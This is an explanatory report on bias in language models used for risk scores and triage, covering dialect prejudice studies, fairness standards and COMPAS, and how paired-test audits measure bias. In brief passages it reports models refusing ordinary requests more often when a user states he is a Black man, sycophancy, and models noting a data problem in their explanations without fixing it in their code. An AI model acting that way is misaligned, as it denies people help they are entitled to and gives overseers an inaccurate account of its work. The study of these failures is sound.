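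In the odds example, reading a call poorly weakens the evidence it provides. Suppose a model has learned that 10% of calls are real emergencies, whoever is calling. One caller describes a relative's stroke, the description has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and the model estimates a 99.9% chance of an emergency. A second caller describes the same symptoms in a dialect that the model reads poorly. If the likelihood ratio is now only 5, the estimate drops to 36%, and the patient has to wait for help.

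*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a separate study by Deas and colleagues, which found that language models routinely distort the sentiment of text in African American Language. The count of documents shows that such text is scarce, but not that the scarcity causes models to misread it. Testing that would require adding more of the dialect to a model's pretraining text and checking whether the misreading declined.

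A model that understands a dialect better does not necessarily judge its speakers more fairly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that larger models predicted text in African American English more accurately than smaller ones, but linked its speakers more strongly with negative stereotypes.

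### Dialect as a proxy

Hofmann and colleagues borrowed their method from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American Language and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt about the person who said it, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities that 12 versions of five language models gave to various adjectives. A second set, in which the tweets did not match in meaning, gave broadly the same results.

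GPT-4 linked speakers of the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The researchers then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence offered was something the defendant had written. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the text was in African American Language and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American Language and 22.8% with standard English. Although no court would try anyone this way, the experiment isolates what a model adds when a case contains no real evidence, because a tweet about a bad dream has no bearing on guilt and so has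 a likelihood ratio of about one.

Deleting race from a record may do little to prevent this. Suppose callers come equally from the two groups with learned rates of 10% and 2%, and 60% of the first group and 3% of the second use a certain turn of phrase. A caller who uses it has a 95% chance of belonging to the first group. If the phrase carries no other information about danger, the learned rate for that caller is 9.6%, close to the 10% for a caller whose record places them in the first group.

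A model may also react to the dialect without inferring race. GPT-4 produced flattering adjectives when the prompt named African Americans, but not when the prompt only contained the dialect. If it had inferred that the speaker was Black and applied the same associations, the adjectives should have been flattering in both cases. Individual features, such as "finna" for the immediate future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and found that neither did so adequately.

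Later studies have reproduced the effect, though its size varies with the model and with how the texts are presented. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated standard English more favourably, though many of the differences were small. Showing both versions together usually widened the gap, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size grew by 52%. Some other versions of Llama, one of the three models, showed weaker effects in the side-by-side test. The findings matter for any system that ranks a queue, because ranking puts cases next to each other.

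Naming the dialect in the side-by-side prompt widened the gap further in two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's result, in which openly naming the group produced more favourable answers. The contrast is less direct than it looks, because Hofmann's open test named a racial group, while these labels named a way of writing.

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern again, in which Llama 3 linked African American Language with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. An audit that averaged over good and bad traits could show little difference in such a model, even though it treats the two sets of speakers quite differently.

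### Copying past decisions

Fine-tuning is the most direct way for skewed data to skew judgements, because the model learns the same kind of label that it will later return. In Pandey's Columbus archive, the code "person with a gun" covers about 28% of domestic conflicts involving a white person and 38% of similar ones involving a non-white person. A model that fitted those records perfectly would assign the code with the same probabilities, provided that something in the text revealed race.

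Turning a probability into a label can then shrink or enlarge the difference. If the software returns the likelier answer and both probabilities are below half, neither call gets the gun code. But if staff had used the code for 45% of calls about one group and 55% of otherwise identical calls about another, the software would use it for none of the first group's calls and all of the second's, widening a 10-point gap in the archive to 100 points in the decisions.

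This is simple imitation, and it requires no hostile text in pretraining. One real example is a model that researchers in Bordeaux trained on past triage decisions.

### What post-training changes

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from producing offensive statements. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the smallest OLMo 2 model's overall CrowS-Pairs score, which went from 59.8% to 59.7%. But the score for race fell from 60% to 56%, and the score for gender rose from 62% to 66%.

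The researchers also examined the internal activity of three pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after post-training. They scrambled the words that name the group, restored the network's internal activity at a single point, and measured how much of the preference for the stereotyped sentence came back. In the later version, activity copied from the earlier version restored about as much of the preference as the later version's own activity did. Copying in the other direction gave a similar result. The two versions seem to represent the stereotype in much the same way.

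Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models openly linked with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0. The adjectives linked with African American English went from −1.1 to −1.0, a change that chance could explain. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal racism, but their discussion also offers a plainer explanation, which is that developers look for open racism and remove it but seldom check for prejudice against the dialect. The two commercial models may also differ in more than human feedback.

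Barnhart and colleagues avoided that problem by training Llama 3 and Mistral themselves on people's choices between better and worse replies, using several methods and datasets. The models' associations with the dialect kept the same overall pattern, while their associations with named racial groups were easier to change. This is better evidence that ordinary preference training leaves dialect associations in place, although the researchers used small models and far less post-training than a commercial developer would.

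Post-training can also overcorrect. Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete sentences drawn from Wikipedia on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man, and almost never when the request was in dialect. The dialect prompt began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its informal tone may have had as much effect as the identity it was meant to signal. Still, someone who states their race to explain a medical risk could get less help as a result.

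*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) mentions work by Karvonen and Marks in which training meant to remove bias sometimes reversed the usual stereotype. In dispatch, an overcorrected model might give a call lower priority when the caller describes an armed suspect as Black. A paired test therefore has to check for shifts in both directions.

Fuentes and Mueller looked for associations that do not show in a model's answers. They recorded the internal activity of three small open models on sentences typical of experts and of beginners, and used the difference as a measure of the model's estimate of a user's competence. Adding this difference to a model's activity changed its decisions. One model, Gemma-2-2B, normally recommended hiring 50% of a set of job candidates. Shifting its activity towards expertise raised that to 75%, and shifting it the other way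 lowered it to 25%.

Without any push, the internal measure of competence varied with the user's stated race, gender or income, but the complexity of the answers hardly varied with race or gender. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups either. The evidence of hidden bias is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. One caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, and some of the variation went against stereotypes, as when Gemma-2-9B gave high competence scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, so the measure did not track that model's hiring decisions.

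Other biases may depend much more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined models' tendency to follow irrelevant cues in a prompt, including *sycophancy*, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. Post-training made the internal signal for these cues three to five times stronger than in the pretrained model. The result comes from one model family, Qwen2.5, and does not concern social groups. The paper also notes that Qwen's developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, so the two stages are not fully separate.

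### Whether the data are the cause

The most convincing way to test a cause is to change it and hold everything else fixed. The 25 recipes in the checkpoint study come close to this, and scores moved by up to 8 points, so the choice of text does affect how far a model favours stereotypes. But the recipes changed many things at once, so they do not show which texts are responsible. *How far can bias go?* (2024) more directly compared a model's behaviour with its entire pretraining data, and found that the model amplified the imbalances in how the data represent groups. However, the study did not test the effect of correcting those imbalances and retraining the model.

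In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction dataset, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 *cognitive biases*, which are tendencies to let irrelevant details affect a choice, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

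The models' bias profiles grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction examples. If the instruction examples had created the biases, models that shared examples should have had similar profiles. On a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping groups, sorting by pretrained model scored 0.10 and sorting by instruction examples scored 0.03. Sorting by pretrained model also scored higher for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

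A score of 0.10 still means the groups are very loose. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the swap traces the biases to the pretrained model but doesn't show that its data produced them. Fine-tuning also affected the biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability sways judgements of logic, T5's score rose from about zero to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from about zero to −0.32.

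The main objection to applying these findings to emergency calls is that the causal evidence comes mostly from small models and stereotype tests. Preferring "lazy" to "diligent" in a sentence about Italians is very different from deciding to send armed officers. The hiring results make this objection worth taking seriously, because a model can treat groups differently internally and still recommend them at similar rates. Hofmann's trials did involve decisions, but nobody traced those decisions to particular training data. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice comes from web text, including mocking imitations of the dialect, and cite other evidence that models absorb prejudices from their training text.

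The objection limits what anyone can conclude about a particular tool, but the data are still a plausible cause. The associations appear early in pretraining, follow the word counts in the text and shift when the text changes. This probably continues beyond 13 billion parameters, and the larger models Hofmann tested showed more dialect prejudice than the smaller ones. Whether these associations affect decisions is much less certain. Fuentes and Mueller showed that they can by altering a model's internal activity, which changed hiring rates, but this intervention may have been far stronger than the effect of a name on a résumé.

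Only the developer of a commercial model can retrain it on corrected data to test whether the original data skewed its judgements. A city that fine-tunes a model on its own dispatch archive could run a similar test. Reviewers who cannot see race would correct a sample of the old dispatch codes. The city would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the original codes and another on the corrected ones, and give both the same ambiguous calls. If it repeated this with enough random seeds to account for chance variation, the difference between the copies' judgements would measure how much the old codes contribute to the skew.

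## When a difference in scores is unfair

Knowing what caused a difference in scores between groups is not enough to tell whether it is unfair. If callers from one district report real emergencies more often than callers from another, a system that gave both districts the same average score would be wrong about at least one of them. Researchers judge such differences by several standards, and a system can meet one while badly failing another.

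### Four standards

As before, *x* is the case, *g* the person's group and *y* the true outcome (1 if the threat or need is real, 0 if not). Let *s* be the system's score, and suppose that the system flags a case when *s* is above a cut-off *t*. For two groups *a* and *b*, the standards are:

- *Equal selection rates*: the system flags the same share of each group, so *P*(*s* > *t* | *g* = *a*) = *P*(*s* > *t* | *g* = *b*).
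- *Equal error rates*: the false-alarm rate, *P*(*s* > *t* | *y* = 0, *g*), is the same in both groups, and so is the miss rate, *P*(*s* ≤ *t* | *y* = 1, *g*).
- *Calibration*: among cases with the same score *r*, the outcome occurs equally often in each group, so *P*(*y* = 1 | *s* = *r*, *g* = *a*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *s* = *r*, *g* = *b*). A stricter version also requires this share to equal *r*, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 are real.
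- *Unchanged answer*: the score stays the same when only the group changes, so *s*(*x*, *a*) = *s*(*x*, *b*) for every case *x*.

A comparison of selection rates does not account for who needed attention. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional shares, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

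Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) show in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* why calibration is a weak requirement: a score that gives everyone the average is calibrated by definition. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, a system could give every member of the first group a score of 0.5 and every member of the second 0.2, using no other information about individual cases, and meet even the strict version of calibration. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would flag everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

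A milder form of this can happen, even with calibrated scores, when a model predicts one group's outcomes poorly. According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach the top of a list.

The unchanged-answer standard resembles a principle in American law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, cite a 1920 decision in which the Supreme Court read the Constitution as requiring that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". In 1976 the court added that a disproportionate effect on one race is relevant but does not prove discrimination by itself. The 1920 wording does not settle who counts as similarly situated, and people disagree about whether two patients who differ only in sex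 do.

### COMPAS and the impossibility result

The best-known conflict between these standards concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

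Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with a medium or high rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. For any group with base rate *p*,

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

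where *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real and *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system flags. If precision is equal in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot also have equal false-alarm rates and equal sensitivity. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

The formula is only bookkeeping, as an example with 1,000 people in each group shows. Base rates are 50% and 20%, precision is 0.7, and sensitivity is 0.6:

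| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All cases flagged (real ones ÷ 0.7) | 429 | 171 |
| False alarms | 129 | 51 |
| People who are not real cases | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 6% |

Each way of closing the gap makes the system worse in another respect. Raising the second group's false-alarm rate to 26% at the same sensitivity would reduce precision there to 37%. Lowering the first group's rate to 6% at the same precision would mean finding only 15% of that group's real cases. Equal selection rates don't help either. If the system flagged 429 people in each group, at most 200 of those in the second group could be real cases, so precision there would be 47% at best. In a similar calculation for COMPAS, Chouldechova found that, with precision equal for both races, lowering the false-alarm rate for Black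 defendants to the rate for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They required strict calibration, the same average score *u* for real cases in both groups, and the same average score *v* for everyone else. A short argument shows why these conditions conflict. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

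*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *v* = *p*, or *v* = *p* × (1 − *u* + *v*)

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *v* = 0 and *u* = 1, which means perfect prediction. Otherwise the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a human dispatcher would not avoid the conflict.

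The conflict arises even if the system is never given anyone's group. But the gap an auditor finds may be larger than the theorem requires. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025), a language model reasoned through each COMPAS case many times, and a second model gave less weight to answers whose reasoning looked biased. The gap in false-alarm rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. A developer therefore cannot cite the theorem to excuse a whole gap without showing how much of it is unavoidable.

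Giving the same answer regardless of group conflicts with calibration when the same evidence indicates different levels of risk in different groups. Broward County used one version of COMPAS for both sexes, and 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reconstructed a lender's risk scores without using race or sex. The scores slightly overestimated women's risk of default and significantly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Calibrating them for each group would help women and hurt Black applicants, so neither standard always favours the disadvantaged group. A calibrated model can also change its answers when only the group changes, as one emergency-triage model did.

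### The base-rate argument

Suppose a system scores one group higher than another, and the records show that the outcome really is more common in the first group. Its defenders can argue as follows:

1. The recorded rates are the true rates.
2. Group membership carries information about a case that the rest of the evidence does not.
3. A decision-maker may use that information, even against the person concerned.
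4. So a difference in scores that matches the base rates is accuracy, not bias.

Some outcomes are recorded more reliably than others. Northpointe built COMPAS to predict new offences, but the data record arrests. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch one group's reoffenders more often, the records have label bias. Assuming that every arrest was justified, this could explain the whole gap between 51% and 39% only if police caught white reoffenders about a quarter less often than Black ones. The arrest data cannot show whether this happened.

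Careless data processing can also distort a base rate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error that had inflated the overall two-year rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well. The error had little effect on the false-alarm and miss rates.

Past help can also hide risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes a group whose members regularly receive an effective treatment because a score classifies them as high risk. The treatment prevents the outcome for some of them, so the score looks too high even if it correctly predicted what would have happened without treatment.

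A defender of the argument can reply that these doubts apply to some outcomes more than others. A death certificate is much better evidence of a death than an arrest is of a crime. And a critic who rejects all records has no way to show that a score is wrong. This reply is good in much of medicine but poor in policing, where the people whose judgement is in question also produce the records.

Even an accurate base rate may add no information about a particular case. Suppose that calls reporting gunshots are real emergencies 80% of the time and calls about a suspicious person 10% of the time, whichever group they concern. If gunshot reports make up four in seven of the first group's calls and one in seven of the second's, the overall rates are 50% and 20%. But a call about a suspicious person has a 10% chance of being real in both groups, so a system that scored it higher for the first group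 would be counting the effect of the gunshot reports twice. An accurate system would give the two groups different average scores but give the same call the same score. To justify an answer that changes in a paired test, a defender of the system has to show that the rates differ among cases with the same evidence.

When they differ, the remaining dispute is moral. In the worked example, the system flags a harmless member of the first group four times as often as a harmless member of the second. Chouldechova shows how such a gap affects punishment. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence and nobody else gets extra time, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.1 extra months in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

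The best defence is that every prediction about a person relies on statistics about other people. In ProPublica's analysis, age was the strongest predictor of a higher COMPAS score, and defendants can't control their age any more than their race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that ignoring group membership, or forcing error rates to be equal, can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect. The women whom COMPAS rated too high are an example.

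A critic can accept all this and still distinguish race from age. Everyone is young for a while, so people share the burden of a rule about age over their lifetimes, while a rule about race burdens the same people every time. If past mistreatment produced the difference in rates, the rule about race also harms them again because of it. This seems the stronger argument where a high score brings punishment or force. It is much weaker where a high score brings help, because the rule then directs more help to the group with the greater need.

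### Chest pain and a suspect's race

Sex is medically relevant in suspected heart attacks, so ignoring it can do harm. Women having a heart attack are somewhat more likely than men to have no chest pain and to report breathlessness or nausea instead. Suppose that among patients with those symptoms, 8% of the women and 4% of the men are having a heart attack, and that equal numbers of each arrive. A model that does not know the patient's sex would give both a score of 6%. The model passes the unchanged-answer test, but if the hospital immediately tests only patients who score above 7%, the women have to wait even though their risk is 8%.

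Giving the model the patient's sex is only a partial remedy. Heart attacks are more common in middle-aged men than in middle-aged women, so a model that used sex only to set a base rate would lower the score of a 45-year-old woman with typical chest pain. Doctors may also have missed heart attacks in women, which would make the recorded rate for women too low. Knowing the patient's sex helps most when the model uses it to interpret symptoms, which requires enough correctly diagnosed cases in women in the training data.

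By contrast, when a 911 caller reports that a Black man is looking into parked cars, his race is a bad reason to raise the priority, though the dispatcher should pass it on because it helps officers find him. The relevant rate is how often calls like this one involve a real threat, not how often members of a group commit crimes. If callers report Black men on weaker grounds, which is one possible reading of the New Orleans records, a smaller share of calls about Black men involve a real threat, and the base-rate argument would support a lower priority. Much of the harm from a mistake also falls on the man, whereas a false alarm about a heart attack usually leads to an unnecessary test for the patient.

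If the rate really were higher after allowing for everything else in the call, ignoring it would harm some victims, including Black victims, by making them wait longer. But a call-taker can usually ask whether the man has tried a door or is holding anything, and the answer is likely to reveal far more about the danger than his race does.

### Language models as risk scorers

The base-rate argument holds only if the model has learned the right rates. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared patients simulated by four language models with real population data on the severity of mental-health problems. In the population, White people's severity scores were 0.755 points higher than Asian people's, and no model reproduced that gap. Two models matched the population in giving Black patients more severe problems than White patients, and the other two gave them less severe problems.

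*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and no clinical evidence. The model sometimes assigned a higher risk to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than to White ones. Some of its answers said that women were at lower risk and others said that men were, and real base rates cannot justify both.

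Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on a task with known outcomes. Each model used ten facts from a census record to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of the models were good at ranking people. Given one person who earned more than that and one who did not, GPT-4o mini gave the first a higher score about 85% of the time. But when it had to choose between two lettered answers, the probabilities it assigned to them were off by an average of 24 percentage points. When it had to state a probability as a number, the average error fell to 5 points. A conventional model trained on 1.5 million records ranked such pairs correctly 90% of the time, with almost no calibration error.

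Post-training was part of the problem. With lettered answers, models that had only been pretrained gave scores close to 0.5, while post-trained versions often gave scores near 0 or 1, even when the facts left the answer very uncertain. A dispatch priority label is also chosen from a fixed list, so the high probability a model assigns to the word "DELTA" may be a poor guide to how likely the danger is.

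In the two worst models for race, a Black person scored 0.17 or 0.13 lower than an Asian person with the same true chance of a high income. No other model showed such a striking gap, and a few pretrained ones tended to score Black people higher. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind today's best. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found, across 31 datasets, that rankings were often useful but calibration was poor, though it too used small or older models.

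The results on reoffending are worse. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, had three models predict whether 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend. In the data, 47.6% reoffended. All three models predicted too many reoffenders in every racial group examined, and the excess was largest for Hispanic defendants. COMPAS and untrained members of the public came close to the right total. The models were no more accurate than the public, and adding the defendant's race did not consistently raise or lower the models' accuracy.

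Conventional models also did better in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which compared methods of reducing bias on six prediction tasks. They were more accurate, and their average difference in sensitivity between groups was about 60% smaller than that of language models. These tasks use tables of facts, which suit conventional models. Language models are more useful when the important information is in free text.

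Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, tested this with the records of 471 homeless people. The models predicted which of four levels of housing each person would reach, from staying on the street to permanent housing. The fairness gap below is how far a group's sensitivity was from the overall figure, on average:

| Llama 3 70B | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
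|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 23% | 0.012 |
| Fine-tuned on past placements | 70% | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned, with summaries of outreach workers' notes | 69% | 0.021 |

The first row shows that a model can have nearly equal error rates across groups while doing no better than a random guess. The summaries seem to have narrowed the gap that fine-tuning opened. But the test set included only about 71 people, perhaps 14 of them women, so a few cases could explain the change.

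Language models can also skew risk scores by writing the software that produces them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, November 2026) examined 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model received a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and had to write a program that predicted an outcome in child welfare, health care or employment. The study did not test how the models would score people themselves.

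In the child-welfare task, the records showed whether a hotline had opened an investigation and whether someone reported the child again within six months. Investigated families received services that lowered the risk of another report. Hotline staff need to know a child's risk if they do *not* investigate, so a program trained on all the records would underestimate the risk to children whom services had helped. If services had reached one group more often, that group's children would look safer than they would be without help. One remedy is to train only on cases that the hotline did not investigate, though this works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

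Without a hint, the six models tested in August never handled this correctly in the child-welfare or health-care tasks. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled it correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt included a few plain sentences about how past decisions affected outcomes, they wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses.

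The low scores partly reflect the wording of the task. The child-welfare prompt asked for a model to predict repeat reports, so a program that did this was arguably following instructions. Many of the responses also included a warning that their predictions reflected past decisions. A correct program could still have the wrong target. In the health-care task, the code that passed predicted a patient's costs, the same stand-in for illness that skewed the results of the hospital program studied by Obermeyer and colleagues.

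## How an audit measures bias

A paired test is the simplest way to find out whether a language model treats groups differently, but the result depends on how the auditor chooses the cases, repeats the runs and counts the changes. A full audit has seven steps:

1. Choose the decision, such as a dispatch priority, and the groups to compare.
2. Draw cases from real records, or write them.
3. Turn each case into a pair whose two versions differ only in the group marker.
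4. Run some cases again, unchanged, to measure the noise floor.
5. Run every pair with the model, prompt and settings that the service will use.
6. Test how often the answer changes and, separately, whether the changes go against one group.
7. Compare the answers with what happened to real people.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, followed most of these steps. They tested how five models assign the Emergency Severity Index, which rates emergency patients from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They drew 9,368 cases from the records of a Boston hospital. The records contained no names, so the researchers gave each patient a first name that fitted the recorded sex and race. They then made a second version of each case, changing the sex and name but keeping the age, complaint, vital signs, history and medication. They left 22 cases unpaired because changing the sex would have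 made no sense, for example when the patient was pregnant.

The mix of cases in the sample affects the measured flip rate. Young and Matthews balanced their sample across levels of urgency, so 16.8% of the cases were at the most urgent level, compared with 5.9% at the hospital. Balancing gives an auditor enough rare cases to study, but the hospital's own flip rate could differ considerably from the sample's. To estimate it, the auditor would have to weight each kind of case by how common it is at the hospital. The sample also needs plenty of ambiguous cases, because a group marker matters most in those.

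A marker should also carry no legitimate information about urgency. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by adding one phrase at a time to children's emergency cases. Its main measure of bias excluded phrases about ambulance arrival or a recent hospital stay, because those facts may be a good reason to see a child sooner.

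They also checked that the models responded to facts that matter. Without this check, a low flip rate means little, because a model that answered "3" to every case would have a flip rate of zero. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the model they had fine-tuned for triage chose a more urgent level in every case.

Running the model as deployed matters because small changes in the setup can have large effects. When Young and Matthews told DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step, its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. In one benchmark on dividing scarce aid, changing the format reversed the direction of the bias. Even a careful copy of the prompt leaves out some information. Young and Matthews say they tested ratings of written summaries rather than triage itself, where a nurse also sees how the patient looks, breathes and walks.

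### Size and direction

Suppose an audit has 1,000 pairs. The model rates the patient as less urgent in the female version of 60 pairs and in the male version of 40. In the other 900 pairs, both versions get the same rating.

flip rate = (60 + 40)/1,000 = 10%

directional ratio = 60/40 = 1.5

The flip rate measures how often the answer changes, and the ratio measures whether the changes go against women. A model with a high flip rate and a ratio of 1 would be erratic but not biased against either sex.

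To test the direction, the auditor sets aside the 900 unchanged pairs and asks whether the 100 flips could have split 60 to 40 by chance. If the model did not favour either sex, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

(*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4

If the model favoured neither sex, a value of at least 4 would occur about 4.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.046). That is just inside the usual 5% limit, but an exact calculation based on coin tosses gives 5.7%, just outside it, so an auditor should test more cases.

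The same proportions mean very different things in audits of different sizes:

| Pairs | Less urgent as female / as male | McNemar's statistic | *p* | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 / 4 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.4 to 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 60 / 40 | 4 | 0.046 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 600 / 400 | 40 | below 0.000001 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

An audit of 100 pairs can't show whether a model is biased. Its results could be consistent with a model that undertriages women five times as often as men, or one that undertriages men twice as often as women.

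Young and Matthews calculated their intervals with a *bootstrap*. They drew pairs at random from their results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the ratio varied. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the ratio was 2.15, with an interval from 1.90 to 2.44.

Auditors who run many tests should expect false alarms. If an auditor compares 20 pairs of groups on an unbiased model, on average one comparison will meet the 5% limit by chance. A common remedy is to divide the limit by the number of tests. Young and Matthews did this for their 20 comparisons between models, which lowered the limit to 0.25%. The result in the example would not come close to meeting that limit.

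### Noise

A model can give different answers to the same case, even when it is set to always choose its most likely next word. Young and Matthews ran 500 cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash at this setting, and 0.4% of the answers changed. They did not measure this variation in the other four models, and treated any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation.

Their results suggest 5% was too low for some models. In one condition, they removed each patient's name, age and sex and changed the pronouns to "they". If this worked as described, the two versions of each pair became identical, so any remaining flips should be noise.

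| Model | Flip rate, full text | Flip rate, details removed | Directional ratio, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nearly all of Gemini's flips seem to be responses to the patient's name or sex. For the last three models in the table, most of the flips could be noise. The comparison is rough, because a case without an age is vaguer and may make a model less consistent. The evidence that DeepSeek is biased against women is still convincing, since noise should affect both sexes equally and the model's ratio fell to 1.00 without the details.

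Noise can also hide bias. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the example had another 100 random flips, half in each direction. The flip rate would double to 20%, but the ratio would fall to 110/90, or about 1.2. McNemar's statistic would drop to 2 (*p* ≈ 0.16), although the model would be as biased as before.

Running each version several times and averaging the answers reduces noise, but it does not add cases. The smallest audit in the first table has 6 flips one way and 4 the other. If an auditor ran it ten times on a model that always gives the same answers and counted every run separately, the totals would be 60 and 40, and the auditor could report *p* = 0.046 without having learned anything new. The auditor should combine the runs for each case before testing the difference, and treat variants of the same case as related.

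Aljohani and colleagues measured stability before they looked for bias. They ran 352 cases through each model five times. Seven of the ten models answered every case the same way in all five runs. Another did so for only 3.7% of the cases, so they excluded it from the rest of the audit.

### Other ways to get a misleading result

First names can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their sex and race. A pair that swaps Claire for Keisha may therefore test several things at once, and calling an 80-year-old Jayden may affect a model's response for reasons unrelated to race. To separate the effects of name and sex, Young and Matthews reran two models with the sex changed and the name kept. Gemini's ratio was 1.00, compared with 1.34 when both changed, and DeepSeek's was 1.57, compared with 2.15. This check also has a weakness, because a man called Keisha is unusual. A better design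 would use many names for each group, match them for age and class, and state the group explicitly in some of the pairs.

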